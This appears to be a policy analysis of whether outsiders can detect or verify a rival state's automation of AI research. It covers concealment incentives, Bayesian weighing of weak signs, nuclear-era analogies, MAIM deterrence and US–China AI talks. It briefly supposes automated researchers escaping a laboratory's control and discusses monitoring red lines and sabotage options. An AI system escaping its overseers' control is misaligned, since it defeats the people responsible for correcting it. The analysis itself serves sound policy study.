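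Forethought's scenarios for a software explosion lead to a similar conclusion. In the accelerating case, with an r of 3, software would improve 32-fold in about ten weeks, before outsiders saw the first model that automated researchers had helped to build. In the slowing case, with an r of 0.7, the same improvement would take about ten months. The earliest warning would arrive about halfway through, when software was already around ten times as efficient, and the latest would arrive after the 32-fold improvement was complete.

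A timely warning is more likely if automation grows gradually, as MIRI and Dean Ball expect, because signs of partial automation could appear before full automation arrives. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours quoted by thezvi, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of the company's work. He projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If a rival followed the same path and its pace of algorithmic progress doubled in August 2026, a warning based on its public models would come between April 2027 and June 2028, or from about eight months before full automation to six months after it.

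## Can a state hide automation, or fake it?

The delays in the last two tables are based on the assumption that a rival keeps releasing models as usual. A rival could try to hide its research automation by changing its releases, publications and hiring, or it could claim more automation than it has. How far an outsider can trust the signs depends on what losses each deception would cause and who would bear them.

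### The price of hiding each sign

The surest way to hide faster progress is to keep the best models inside the laboratory, where no outsider can test them. Companies already delay releases for ordinary reasons, so a few extra months would attract little notice. But the delay costs sales. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher formerly at OpenAI, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a business customer might pay $200 a month for the best model and $20 or $50 for a slightly weaker one (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). The best model might do eight or nine of ten daily tasks correctly and the weaker one five or six, and somebody has to find the mistakes. On Yao's figures, a company that sold only its second-best model would lose at least three quarters of its income from such a customer.

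Freed computing power would offset part of that loss. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told the same conference that serving customers took up the vast majority of his team's compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 80% of its chips for customers and 20% for research. If withholding its best model halved demand, it could move another 40% of its chips to research, tripling its research compute. A laboratory with automated researchers would have plenty of use for the extra chips.

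A start-up that depends on sales could not do this for long. MiniMax earns over 70% of its revenue outside China, according to CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades*, and foreign customers can switch to an American model. Alibaba or Tencent could cover the losses with profits from their other businesses, and a government could fund a laboratory that sold nothing.

A laboratory that stopped releasing models would look suspicious, so it might release weaker ones on its usual schedule. If its public models went on gaining 14 points a year on a capability index while its private ones gained 28, a test of the slope would find no change. After a year, the private models would be a year ahead. The laboratory could easily make weaker models by stopping training early, but it would give up the lead it could have had over its competitors. If several companies had sped up,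 a government would have to persuade all of them to do the same.

If outsiders can download a weaker model, they may still find evidence of a stronger private one. A small model distilled from a much stronger one may be unusually good for its size, although distilling an American model would have the same effect.

A state gives up less if its laboratories stop publishing, though this makes recruitment harder because researchers build careers on their papers. An outsider could learn something from the silence only if other laboratories were still publishing. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has automated its research, and that 90% of laboratories that had done so would stop publishing. If 60% of laboratories that have not automated also stop, to protect their methods from competitors, silence raises the estimate only to 14%. If only 5% of them stop, it raises the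 estimate to 67%.

A laboratory could also cheaply hide automation from anyone tracking its hiring by keeping researchers whose work AI had taken over. Z.ai's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply average pay of just under 1 million yuan a year. Keeping 200 such researchers would cost about 197 million yuan a year, less than 5% of the company's research spending. The laboratory may not need to do this, since automation probably increases hiring until nearly all the research is automated.

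| Sign | How a rival could hide it | Main cost | What could still give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gains in capability | Keep the best models private | Lost sales, unless a parent company or the state pays | Staff, or customers with early access |
| Release dates | Release weaker models on the usual schedule | The lead the company could have had | Small models that are too good for their size |
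| Research output | Stop publishing | Harder recruitment | The silence, if competitors still publish |
| Hiring | Keep paying people whom AI has replaced | Under 5% of research spending for 200 people at Z.ai | Staff who leave and talk |

### Companies and governments want different things

A company has strong reasons to exaggerate its automation. Investors who believe in a self-training system will pay more for the shares, and engineers may want to work on it. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its share price had risen roughly 475% by the time it released its M2.7 model in March. Z.ai said in September that it would spend about 60% of a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

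Some companies also have a reason to understate their automation. OpenAI's safety policy treats fully automated AI research as a critical risk, and one indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that point, the policy requires the company to halt further development until it has defined suitable safeguards, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). An American company that announced full automation could therefore be committing itself to halt development.

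A government may want its laboratories to look weak. Arnold's article in AI Frontiers argues that China, under the threat of sabotage, could rationally spread false information to seem less advanced than it is. Looking strong can also bring trade restrictions. In an August 2026 interview, published as Fudan University's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), the Chinese interviewers said American alarm at successive Chinese models was close to panic and noted reports that Washington had considered banning them.

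The same government may want to boast for prestige or deterrence. Under MAIM, a state that says it is close to automating its research invites an attack while its rivals can still stop it. Claiming that it has already succeeded might discourage an attack, but only if its rivals believed that sabotage would come too late.

Beijing could probably make companies keep quiet if it chose to, since Arnold notes that Chinese firms must assist the government. It might also restrict releases for other reasons, which would hide a speed-up even if nobody intended that. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional future in which Chinese companies share powerful models with ministries and a few large firms before releasing them, because the models could be used in cyberattacks. Anthropic handled Mythos Preview in a similar way. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Beijing was consulting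 companies on how to stop the West acquiring China's advanced technologies (listed as further reading in the Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China*).

### What Chinese laboratories say about self-improvement

At the January conference, Yao said that AI was already learning to improve itself, though he described this as a gradual change rather than a sudden leap. His main example was an American model, Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, was gloomier about China's position. He said the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies keep most of their best models closed and Chinese successes with open models can give a false impression.

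MiniMax has made more specific claims. In February 2026 it said AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. In March it said its M2.7 model was handling 30% to 50% of its reinforcement learning team's workflow, including experiment tracking, debugging and code fixes, while people made the critical decisions. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the company also let M2.7 work on its own for more than 100 rounds to improve another model's programming performance. In each round it studied the failures, changed the code, tested the result and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reported a 30% gain on its internal tests.

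Other companies have been just as enthusiastic. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told policymakers and investors in March that she expected "self-evolution" to dominate the field for the next twelve months (Chow 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks), while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

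The most detailed public plan came from 35 Chinese researchers, including some at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, appeared on 10 September 2026 and sets out five levels:

1. AI carries out upgrades that people have designed.
2. AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. AI decides what it needs to learn next.
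4. AI decides how to adapt after its release.
5. AI redesigns the process of improvement itself.

The researchers sorted 491 papers into these levels, with 75.4% at the lowest two and 5.9% at Level 5. A Level 5 system is not necessarily fully automated, because people may still set its goals and veto its releases. The percentages also describe published experiments, which may differ a good deal from a company's everyday work.

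The plan has no timetable, and its researchers consider lasting gains over successive generations of models an open problem. They think programming offers the clearest route, because a computer can test a software change immediately, while experiments in robotics or medicine are slow and expensive. The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science asked Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, about it for the article *Could AI ever build itself?* Bentley called the idea that AIs would start generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense", partly because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

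### What independent tests can confirm

Outsiders can check how good a Chinese model is more easily than they can check how much it helped to build itself. When Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April 2026, it said the model had spent more than 600 rounds optimising a database until it answered 21,500 queries a second. The best earlier result was 3,547, by Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude had been limited to 50 rounds, so much of the sixfold difference may come from the extra rounds. On another task, speeding up machine learning code, Claude was still ahead, with a 4.2x speedup to GLM-5.1's 3.6x. Z.ai ran all the demonstrations itself, and The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reported that there were no independent evaluations yet.

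Independent scores followed, but they showed only that Z.ai's models were improving at about the same pace as the world's best. A laboratory could keep that pace with AI doing a lot of the work, as Anthropic's example shows, or only a little.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why good scores are not enough. A claim that a system has become better differs from a claim that it has become better at making improvements. They examined 90 research papers that described their own systems as self-improving:

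| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Tests on tasks that had played no part in choosing the changes | 60% |
| Checks on two or more complete repeats of the process | 22% |

Repeats matter because a single successful run may have been lucky. Only four of the 26 papers that claimed a better method of improvement compared the old and new methods from the same starting point with the same budget. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. If the new method does better in this test, the method has improved. Without the test, the gain may have come from a better starting system or more computing.

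The audit covered academic papers, not company announcements, but the same questions apply to MiniMax's claim. If M2.7 used the internal tests to decide which changes to keep, a 30% gain on those tests would probably overstate the real improvement. One run of 100 rounds also can't show whether another run would do as well.

Claims that come with code are easier to check. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University put their ASI-Evolve system on GitHub. It designed a version of the attention mechanism that gained 0.97 points on a benchmark, compared with 0.34 for a human design, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*. Anyone with enough chips can repeat the experiment. But one of the system's developers told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that people always supplied the initial purpose and core ideas.

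A government could run its own swap test on models it can download. It could give Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 the same small model to improve, with the same compute and number of attempts, and repeat the trial several times. If GLM-5.2 did much better, Z.ai would have a better automated researcher, but the government still wouldn't know how much of its research Z.ai had given to that model.

### What an open statement is worth

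A statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Z.ai's shares had been trading for two days when Tang said that China might be falling further behind, which was unlikely to help the company. But a Chinese scientist might also stress the American lead to argue for more state support or to avoid provoking tighter export controls.

Foreigners may hear a particularly cautious version. The blog post *Mandate of AI* describes Chinese researchers giving a group of Western visitors the same modest answer, that they wanted AI to replace them. The post argues that the safest thing to tell a Westerner who might write it down is something that fits the state's goals. Many people giving the same answer is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

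A laboratory's choice of words can also mislead. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Chinese laboratories have been pursuing much the same thing as American ones without calling it recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop" that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, but presented the work in terms of the government's plans to spread AI through the economy. Qian doesn't think the laboratories were deliberately hiding their aims, and automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about superintelligence.

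An analyst who counted mentions of self-improvement would have underestimated the institute in 2025 and might overestimate its imitators now. MiniMax said its later M4 model led Chinese and open-source models on a list of tasks that included "RSI." The company's vocabulary changed within a year, possibly much more than its research did.

Z.ai's tone has also shifted. In autumn 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that AI would probably still fall far short of people in many areas by 2030, according to The Independent Singapore's *Zhipu AI CEO*. A year later the company was raising money for a system that trains itself. Its models had improved a great deal in the meantime, but it had also acquired shareholders, so the change in tone may not be due only to technical progress.

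Specific claims are better evidence than predictions because insiders can contradict them. If MiniMax says that AI does 30% to 50% of one team's workflow and a former employee later puts it at 10%, the company will have to explain the difference. Xiaomi doesn't face that risk when it makes a statement about the biggest trend of the year.

### Missing physics papers, 1942

Governments have made similar inferences before, with mixed results. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. They published the finding in an American journal, where it drew no response. Early in 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flyorov looked through foreign journals in a library and found that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. He wrote to Stalin that April, arguing that the silence was proof of vigorous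 secret work abroad.

He was right about the secrecy, but he could not have used it to work out when the bomb project began, because American physicists had started withholding fission papers in 1940, more than a year before President Roosevelt approved a full effort to build a bomb. Moscow also had evidence besides the letter, since Soviet agents had obtained British bomb studies in the autumn of 1941. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942.

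Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had published freely until then and had few ordinary reasons to stop. Today's AI companies have commercial reasons to say little, so silence across the industry is weaker evidence. An analyst would learn more if one laboratory went quiet while its competitors kept publishing, or if well-known researchers stopped publishing without changing jobs.

### The Soviet bomb, 1949

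A CIA memorandum of 1 July 1949, since declassified, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

On 3 September an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a filter. After more flights, laboratories identified the dust as debris from an atomic explosion, and a panel of scientists agreed on 19 September. The next day the CIA issued an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, evidently because its analysts had not been told of the finding. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

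Moscow had said nothing about its first atomic test. Two days after Truman announced it, the Soviet news agency TASS claimed that the country had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. The Soviet government had first kept quiet about a real achievement and then exaggerated how long ago it had happened. Washington worked out the right date from the test's radioactive dust, since neither Moscow's silence nor its claim would have revealed it.

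The aircraft were there because in September 1947, when most analysts thought a Soviet bomb was years away, American officials had told the Air Force to detect foreign tests. Even so, the system could confirm the test only after it happened.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American analysts then made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik that October. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962.

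The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

American satellites began to return film of Soviet territory in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles. By September, with much better photographic coverage, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, though the true number was about four.

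The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could produce, but many people treated it as a forecast of what the industry would produce. People could make the same mistake with AI. If a model can do a researcher's work, its developer could automate some research, but the developer may not do so because it is short of chips or doesn't trust the model.

Khrushchev's bluff worked for about four years, and it gave American politicians a reason to demand more missiles. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that the United States had the stronger nuclear force.

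### What is different about AI

Automated research leaves no trace comparable to the debris from a nuclear explosion, which no government could keep inside its borders. That debris showed that a bomb had gone off, what it was made of and roughly when. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether people or AI systems choose its experiments, and automation doesn't happen on a particular day, as a bomb test does.

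Satellites settled the missile gap dispute because the question was how many launchers existed, and launch sites are large enough to photograph. But an exact count of China's data centres would not show how much of its AI research was automated.

Unlike the Soviet Union with its bombs, however, Chinese companies sell their AI models. They also report to shareholders and let outsiders download many of the models, so an American analyst can test a rival's technology within days of its release, though the company still decides which models to release. To cut off this access, a government would have to interfere with a business that has customers all over the world, and outsiders would notice.

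Analysts could also easily see concealment where there was none. In March 2026 MiniMax kept M2.7 closed after building its reputation on open models. Z.ai had recently released a closed model, GLM-5 Turbo, and Alibaba's Qwen team was reportedly moving in the same direction. An analyst might have suspected that Beijing had ordered companies to hide what Chinese models could do, especially as MiniMax had just said that M2.7 helped to develop itself. CIW instead attributed the shift to newly listed companies needing to earn more from their models. DeepSeek kept its models open throughout, and MiniMax later presented its next major model, M3, as open-source.

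## Is the evidence good enough to act on?

MiniMax's decision to close a model looked suspicious but had an ordinary commercial explanation. Much of what a government can learn about a rival from outside is similarly ambiguous, so officials have to judge what several weak signs show together, and then what action they would justify.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. To use it, an analyst needs a prior, which is an estimate of how likely full automation seemed before the analyst saw a sign of it. The analyst also needs the rates at which the sign appears when a rival has fully automated its research and when it has not.

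Suppose the prior probability that the rival has fully automated its AI research is 5%. A run of models that look too good for their known compute appears 80% of the time if the rival has done so and 20% of the time if it has not. These rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and nobody could yet measure the 80%, because no laboratory is publicly known to have reached full automation.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 rivals in this position, 50 have automated their research, and 40 of those show the sign. The other 950 have not, but 190 of them show it too. About 17% of the rivals with the sign (40 of 230) have therefore automated their research, compared with about 1% of those without it (10 of 770).

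A second sign with the same rates, independent of the first, would appear in 32 of the 40 automated rivals and 38 of the 190 others, raising the probability of automation to about 46% (32 out of 70). An analyst who saw both signs and concluded that the rival had automated its AI research would still be slightly more likely to be wrong than right, even though each sign is four times as common among automated rivals.

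The answer depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior | Sign absent | One sign | Two independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 1% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 6% | 50% | 80% |

Two analysts could agree on every fact about a Chinese laboratory and on how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, yet one could put the probability of full automation at 14% and the other at 80% because they started with different views of how plausible it was. Release dates and staff counts can't resolve that difference.

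The 20% rate may also be too low. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method gave false alarms 38% of the time on average. At that rate, one sign would raise the probability only from 5% to 10%. Partial automation could also produce the sign, as Anthropic's faster pace suggests. If that made the sign appear 40% of the time without full automation, two independent signs would raise the probability to only 17%.

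### Why a second sign may add little

The 46% figure assumes that the signs of automation are independent, but a hidden compute build-up can produce several of them at once. A rival that secretly doubled its chips might seem to make faster algorithmic progress, release models more often and get more out of each researcher.

Suppose that half of the 190 false alarms for each sign come from hidden chip build-ups, which always produce both signs. Then 95 rivals that have not automated show both signs because of a build-up, and about 11 more show both by coincidence. Since 32 automated rivals also show both, the probability that a rival showing both has automated is 32 out of 138, or about 23%. The second sign raises the probability by 6 percentage points instead of 29.

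An analyst would learn more from checking for a hidden build-up of computing power than from finding a third sign that a build-up could also cause. If cloud providers' customer records and chip sales showed no hidden build-up, the probability of automation would rise above 70%. If they showed one, it would explain both signs, and the probability would fall back to about 5%. This last figure assumes that build-ups are equally common among rivals that have automated and rivals that have not.

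Other causes can also make the signs appear together. A laboratory that raises a lot of money may buy chips, hire better researchers and release more models within a few months. Copying an American breakthrough would speed up both a company's progress on models and its releases.

### When a missing sign means little

In the first example, a steady pace of progress lowered the probability from 5% to about 1%. This is reassuring only if the analyst has tested the rival's best models.

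Suppose half of the fully automated rivals keep their best models private and release weaker ones that improve at the ordinary rate. Outsiders would see the sign in only 20% of those rivals, the same share as among rivals that had not automated. Overall, 25 of the 50 automated rivals would show no sign, along with 760 of the others, so the probability of full automation after seeing no sign would be about 3%. If every automated rival hid its best models, the probability would stay at 5% whether or not the analyst saw the sign.

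The absence of signs of research automation is better evidence about a start-up that depends on sales than about a state-funded laboratory, because state funding lets the laboratory withhold its models.

### How sure is sure enough?

The probability at which a government should act depends on the cost of each mistake. In a simplified form, sabotage makes sense only if:

p × harm avoided if the rival has automated > (1 − p) × harm done if it has not

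If the probability of full automation is 17%, the harm avoided would have to be at least 4.75 times the harm done by attacking an innocent rival to justify an attack. At 46%, it would have to be about 1.2 times as large.

Leaders who believe that a rival with superintelligence would dominate them permanently may rate the first harm so high that they need hardly any evidence. If they thought it 20 times as bad as a mistaken attack, the formula's threshold for striking would be a probability of just under 5%. That is below the prior in the example, so they would strike without any evidence.

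In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes a fearful government that suspects a rival has made a breakthrough and can either wait for better information or attack. It knows its rival faces the same choice, so each side has a reason to strike first. Poor evidence is therefore dangerous even if neither side is automating AI research.

The formula gives a higher threshold if sabotage works badly. MIRI expects attacks on AI projects to delay them, not end them. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. If sabotage prevented only a quarter of the harm, the threshold in the last example would rise from about 5% to 17%. Retaliation would raise the threshold further, since a state can face retaliation even when its suspicion was right.

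### The dispute over MAIM

MAIM depends on each side knowing when to carry out its threat of sabotage. Arnold argued in August 2025 that poor observation would produce both false alarms and missed detections. He wrote that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter as much to progress as chips and data centres. The work is also spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States, and a breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it. Closer spying might not help, because it looks much like stealing a rival's technology and could raise tensions.

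MIRI's essay lists seven conditions for deterrence and reaches a similar conclusion. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the action that would trigger a response. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor the line, and the threatening state must be able to communicate it. The essay concludes that MAIM's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

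A line at full automation also leaves little time to respond, because it is so close to the danger. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, is difficult too, because developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do. A model trained to program well will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI also finds this argument circular. If a state cannot tell whether its rival has crossed the line without inspections, it cannot credibly threaten to punish the crossing in order to get them. It would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, and other states would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

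Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise further doubts, warning that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. They also argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its own programme as by having rivals destroy it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja quote these doubts in their defence of MAIM.

An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a government would probably not recognise the threshold even after its rival had crossed it. Despite the debris from the 1949 Soviet test, some senior American officials did not accept that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb until they saw more intelligence. The essay suggests that people may also take time to accept that superintelligence has arrived.

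Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But they argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. They think MAIM's escalation ladder, talks about red lines and verification measures would make those attacks less likely to start by mistake.

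This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't give a government better evidence. The verification measures would, though they require the rival's cooperation, and a state facing the problem today has only the signs it can see from outside.

### Can deterrence tolerate ambiguity?

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that use deliberately loose words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, but they think governments could start with a somewhat vague line and clarify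 it in talks.

Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it expected no response.

In these examples, the event is visible even though the line is vague. A country notices when its power grid fails, and radar can track a drone. With research automation, a government could draw a clear line and still not know whether its rival had crossed it.

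The difference matters because a threat deters only if crossing the line makes an attack more likely. Suppose a government attacks whenever it sees the sign in the earlier example. A rival that automates openly faces an 80% chance of attack and a rival that refrains faces 20%, so refraining removes most of the risk. But a rival that automates and keeps its best models private also faces only 20%, so it can avoid the extra risk without giving up its automated researchers. The government would also attack one in five rivals that refrained.

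Deterrence can therefore work with a good deal of vagueness about the line, but with much less uncertainty about what the rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer, writing that if a rival hardens its data centres and rejects demands for transparency after several smaller acts of sabotage, others will have ample confirmation of its intentions. But a company may also harden its systems against thieves, and a government may refuse inspections because it doesn't want foreigners looking at its technology.

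Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. This would reduce the uncertainty, but the drawback is serious, because a spy who can check how a laboratory does its research can probably also copy its models.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early sabotage could itself tell a rival that it has crossed a line. They also say that MAIM works even if the victim doesn't know who attacked it. It would be hard for one act of sabotage to send that message anonymously. If engineers can't explain why a training run failed, they will probably look for a fault in their own software, and their government won't learn which activity to stop.

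Delaney guesses that MAIM has about a 25% chance of working, the product of three probabilities. Assuming that the United States is ahead, he gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. He cites the lack of clear red lines as one reason to doubt the second step. He doesn't treat mistaken attacks as a separate risk, so his estimate can't show how often MAIM would lead a state to sabotage a rival that had automated nothing.

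### Matching the response to the evidence

Governments have many options between ignoring a sign of automation and attacking a data centre. They need less evidence for responses that have smaller downsides and are easier to reverse.

| Evidence | Probability in the example | Reasonable response | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 17% | Closer collection: more tests of the rival's models, chip counts, company filings | Wasted effort, and some friction if the rival discovers the spying |
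| Two signs that could share a cause | 23% | Look for evidence that separates the causes, and put questions to the rival government | Some embarrassment |
| Two signs, with a hidden compute build-up ruled out | Above 70% | Formal demands for transparency, limits on chips and cloud services, stronger defences at home | Trade retaliation, and a rival less willing to talk |
| Evidence from inside the laboratory, such as records, inspections or several well-placed witnesses | Depends on the source | Coercion becomes arguable, starting with reversible measures | Possibly war |

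The 70% probability in the third row depends on the invented rates, so it is a weaker justification for sabotage than it may appear, even though it easily passes the test in the formula. If partial automation produced each sign 40% of the time, as it plausibly could, the same evidence would give a probability of 17%. An official can lift an unnecessary chip restriction once better information arrives, but can't undo a missile strike.

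Some responses make sense however likely it is that a rival will soon automate its AI research. A government can protect its own laboratories from theft, strengthen its cyber defences and pay for research on verification without threatening anyone. Delaney recommends investing in verification even to people who oppose MAIM, because it would keep a future agreement possible.

Limits on chips fall between these and coercion. In November 2026 the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies might rent, according to *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. Washington could do this without proving that China had automated its research, and fewer chips would slow automated and human researchers alike. Rental limits could also make a compute build-up harder to hide, if cloud companies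 check who their customers are. However, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and a government that feels under attack is less likely to answer questions.

Delaney ranks possible coercive attacks from cyberattacks on training runs, through unattributed sabotage and the assassination of researchers, to missile and nuclear strikes. Even the mildest should require evidence that cannot be explained by the rival buying chips, copying a competitor or using AI as an assistant. Release dates, staff numbers and benchmark scores cannot provide such evidence.

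MIRI would avoid the problem by moving the red line to something easier to see, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres. Satellites and trade records can help monitor both. The evidence would be much better, but the line would also forbid a lot of harmless work, and MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Could Washington simply ask?

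Asking has few downsides compared with the other responses, and the United States and China created a forum for it in spring 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks on AI safety. Progress was slow, and shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reported that senior American officials doubted whether anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. An American official also told the paper that an article by China's spy chief, which warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, accurately reflected private thinking in Beijing.

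The first dialogue took place that month, alongside trade negotiations. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. After the summit both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a communication channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement.

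In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American side calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese side calls them the "AI Dialogue." Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. People answering a question about "SI research" could therefore understand it in two very different ways.

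The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

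VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement concerns military decisions, so a laboratory could hand all its research to AI without breaking it. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

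The incident channel is poorly suited to learning about research automation. Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Beijing might use the channel if automated researchers escaped a Chinese laboratory's control, but it would have no reason to if they were working as intended.

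The dialogue is more suitable, since an American delegation could raise research automation as part of the discussion of human judgment. It could ask whether any laboratory lets AI choose and run experiments without a person's approval, and what the government would do if one did. Such specific questions are more useful than a general request for reassurance, because inspectors, former employees or company filings might later contradict the answers.

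Beijing has no obligation to reply, and Washington has no way to check any answer. A denial would therefore be weak evidence. So would a refusal to answer, since American officials might also decline to describe work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. But the talks would let each side explain which activities alarm it, and why. An analyst who noticed a jump in a rival's pace of algorithmic progress could also ask whether a new data centre was responsible, and then look for the data centre.

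In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Research automation happens before release, so discussions about releases alone would miss the most important models.

The timing of the talks is a further limit. UDN reported that the second round would be on 27 November, a little over two months after the first. At the tenfold pace that *Superintelligence Strategy* considers, a laboratory would make almost two years' worth of progress between those meetings. The incident channel might be quick enough, but only if both governments agreed to use it for questions as well as warnings.
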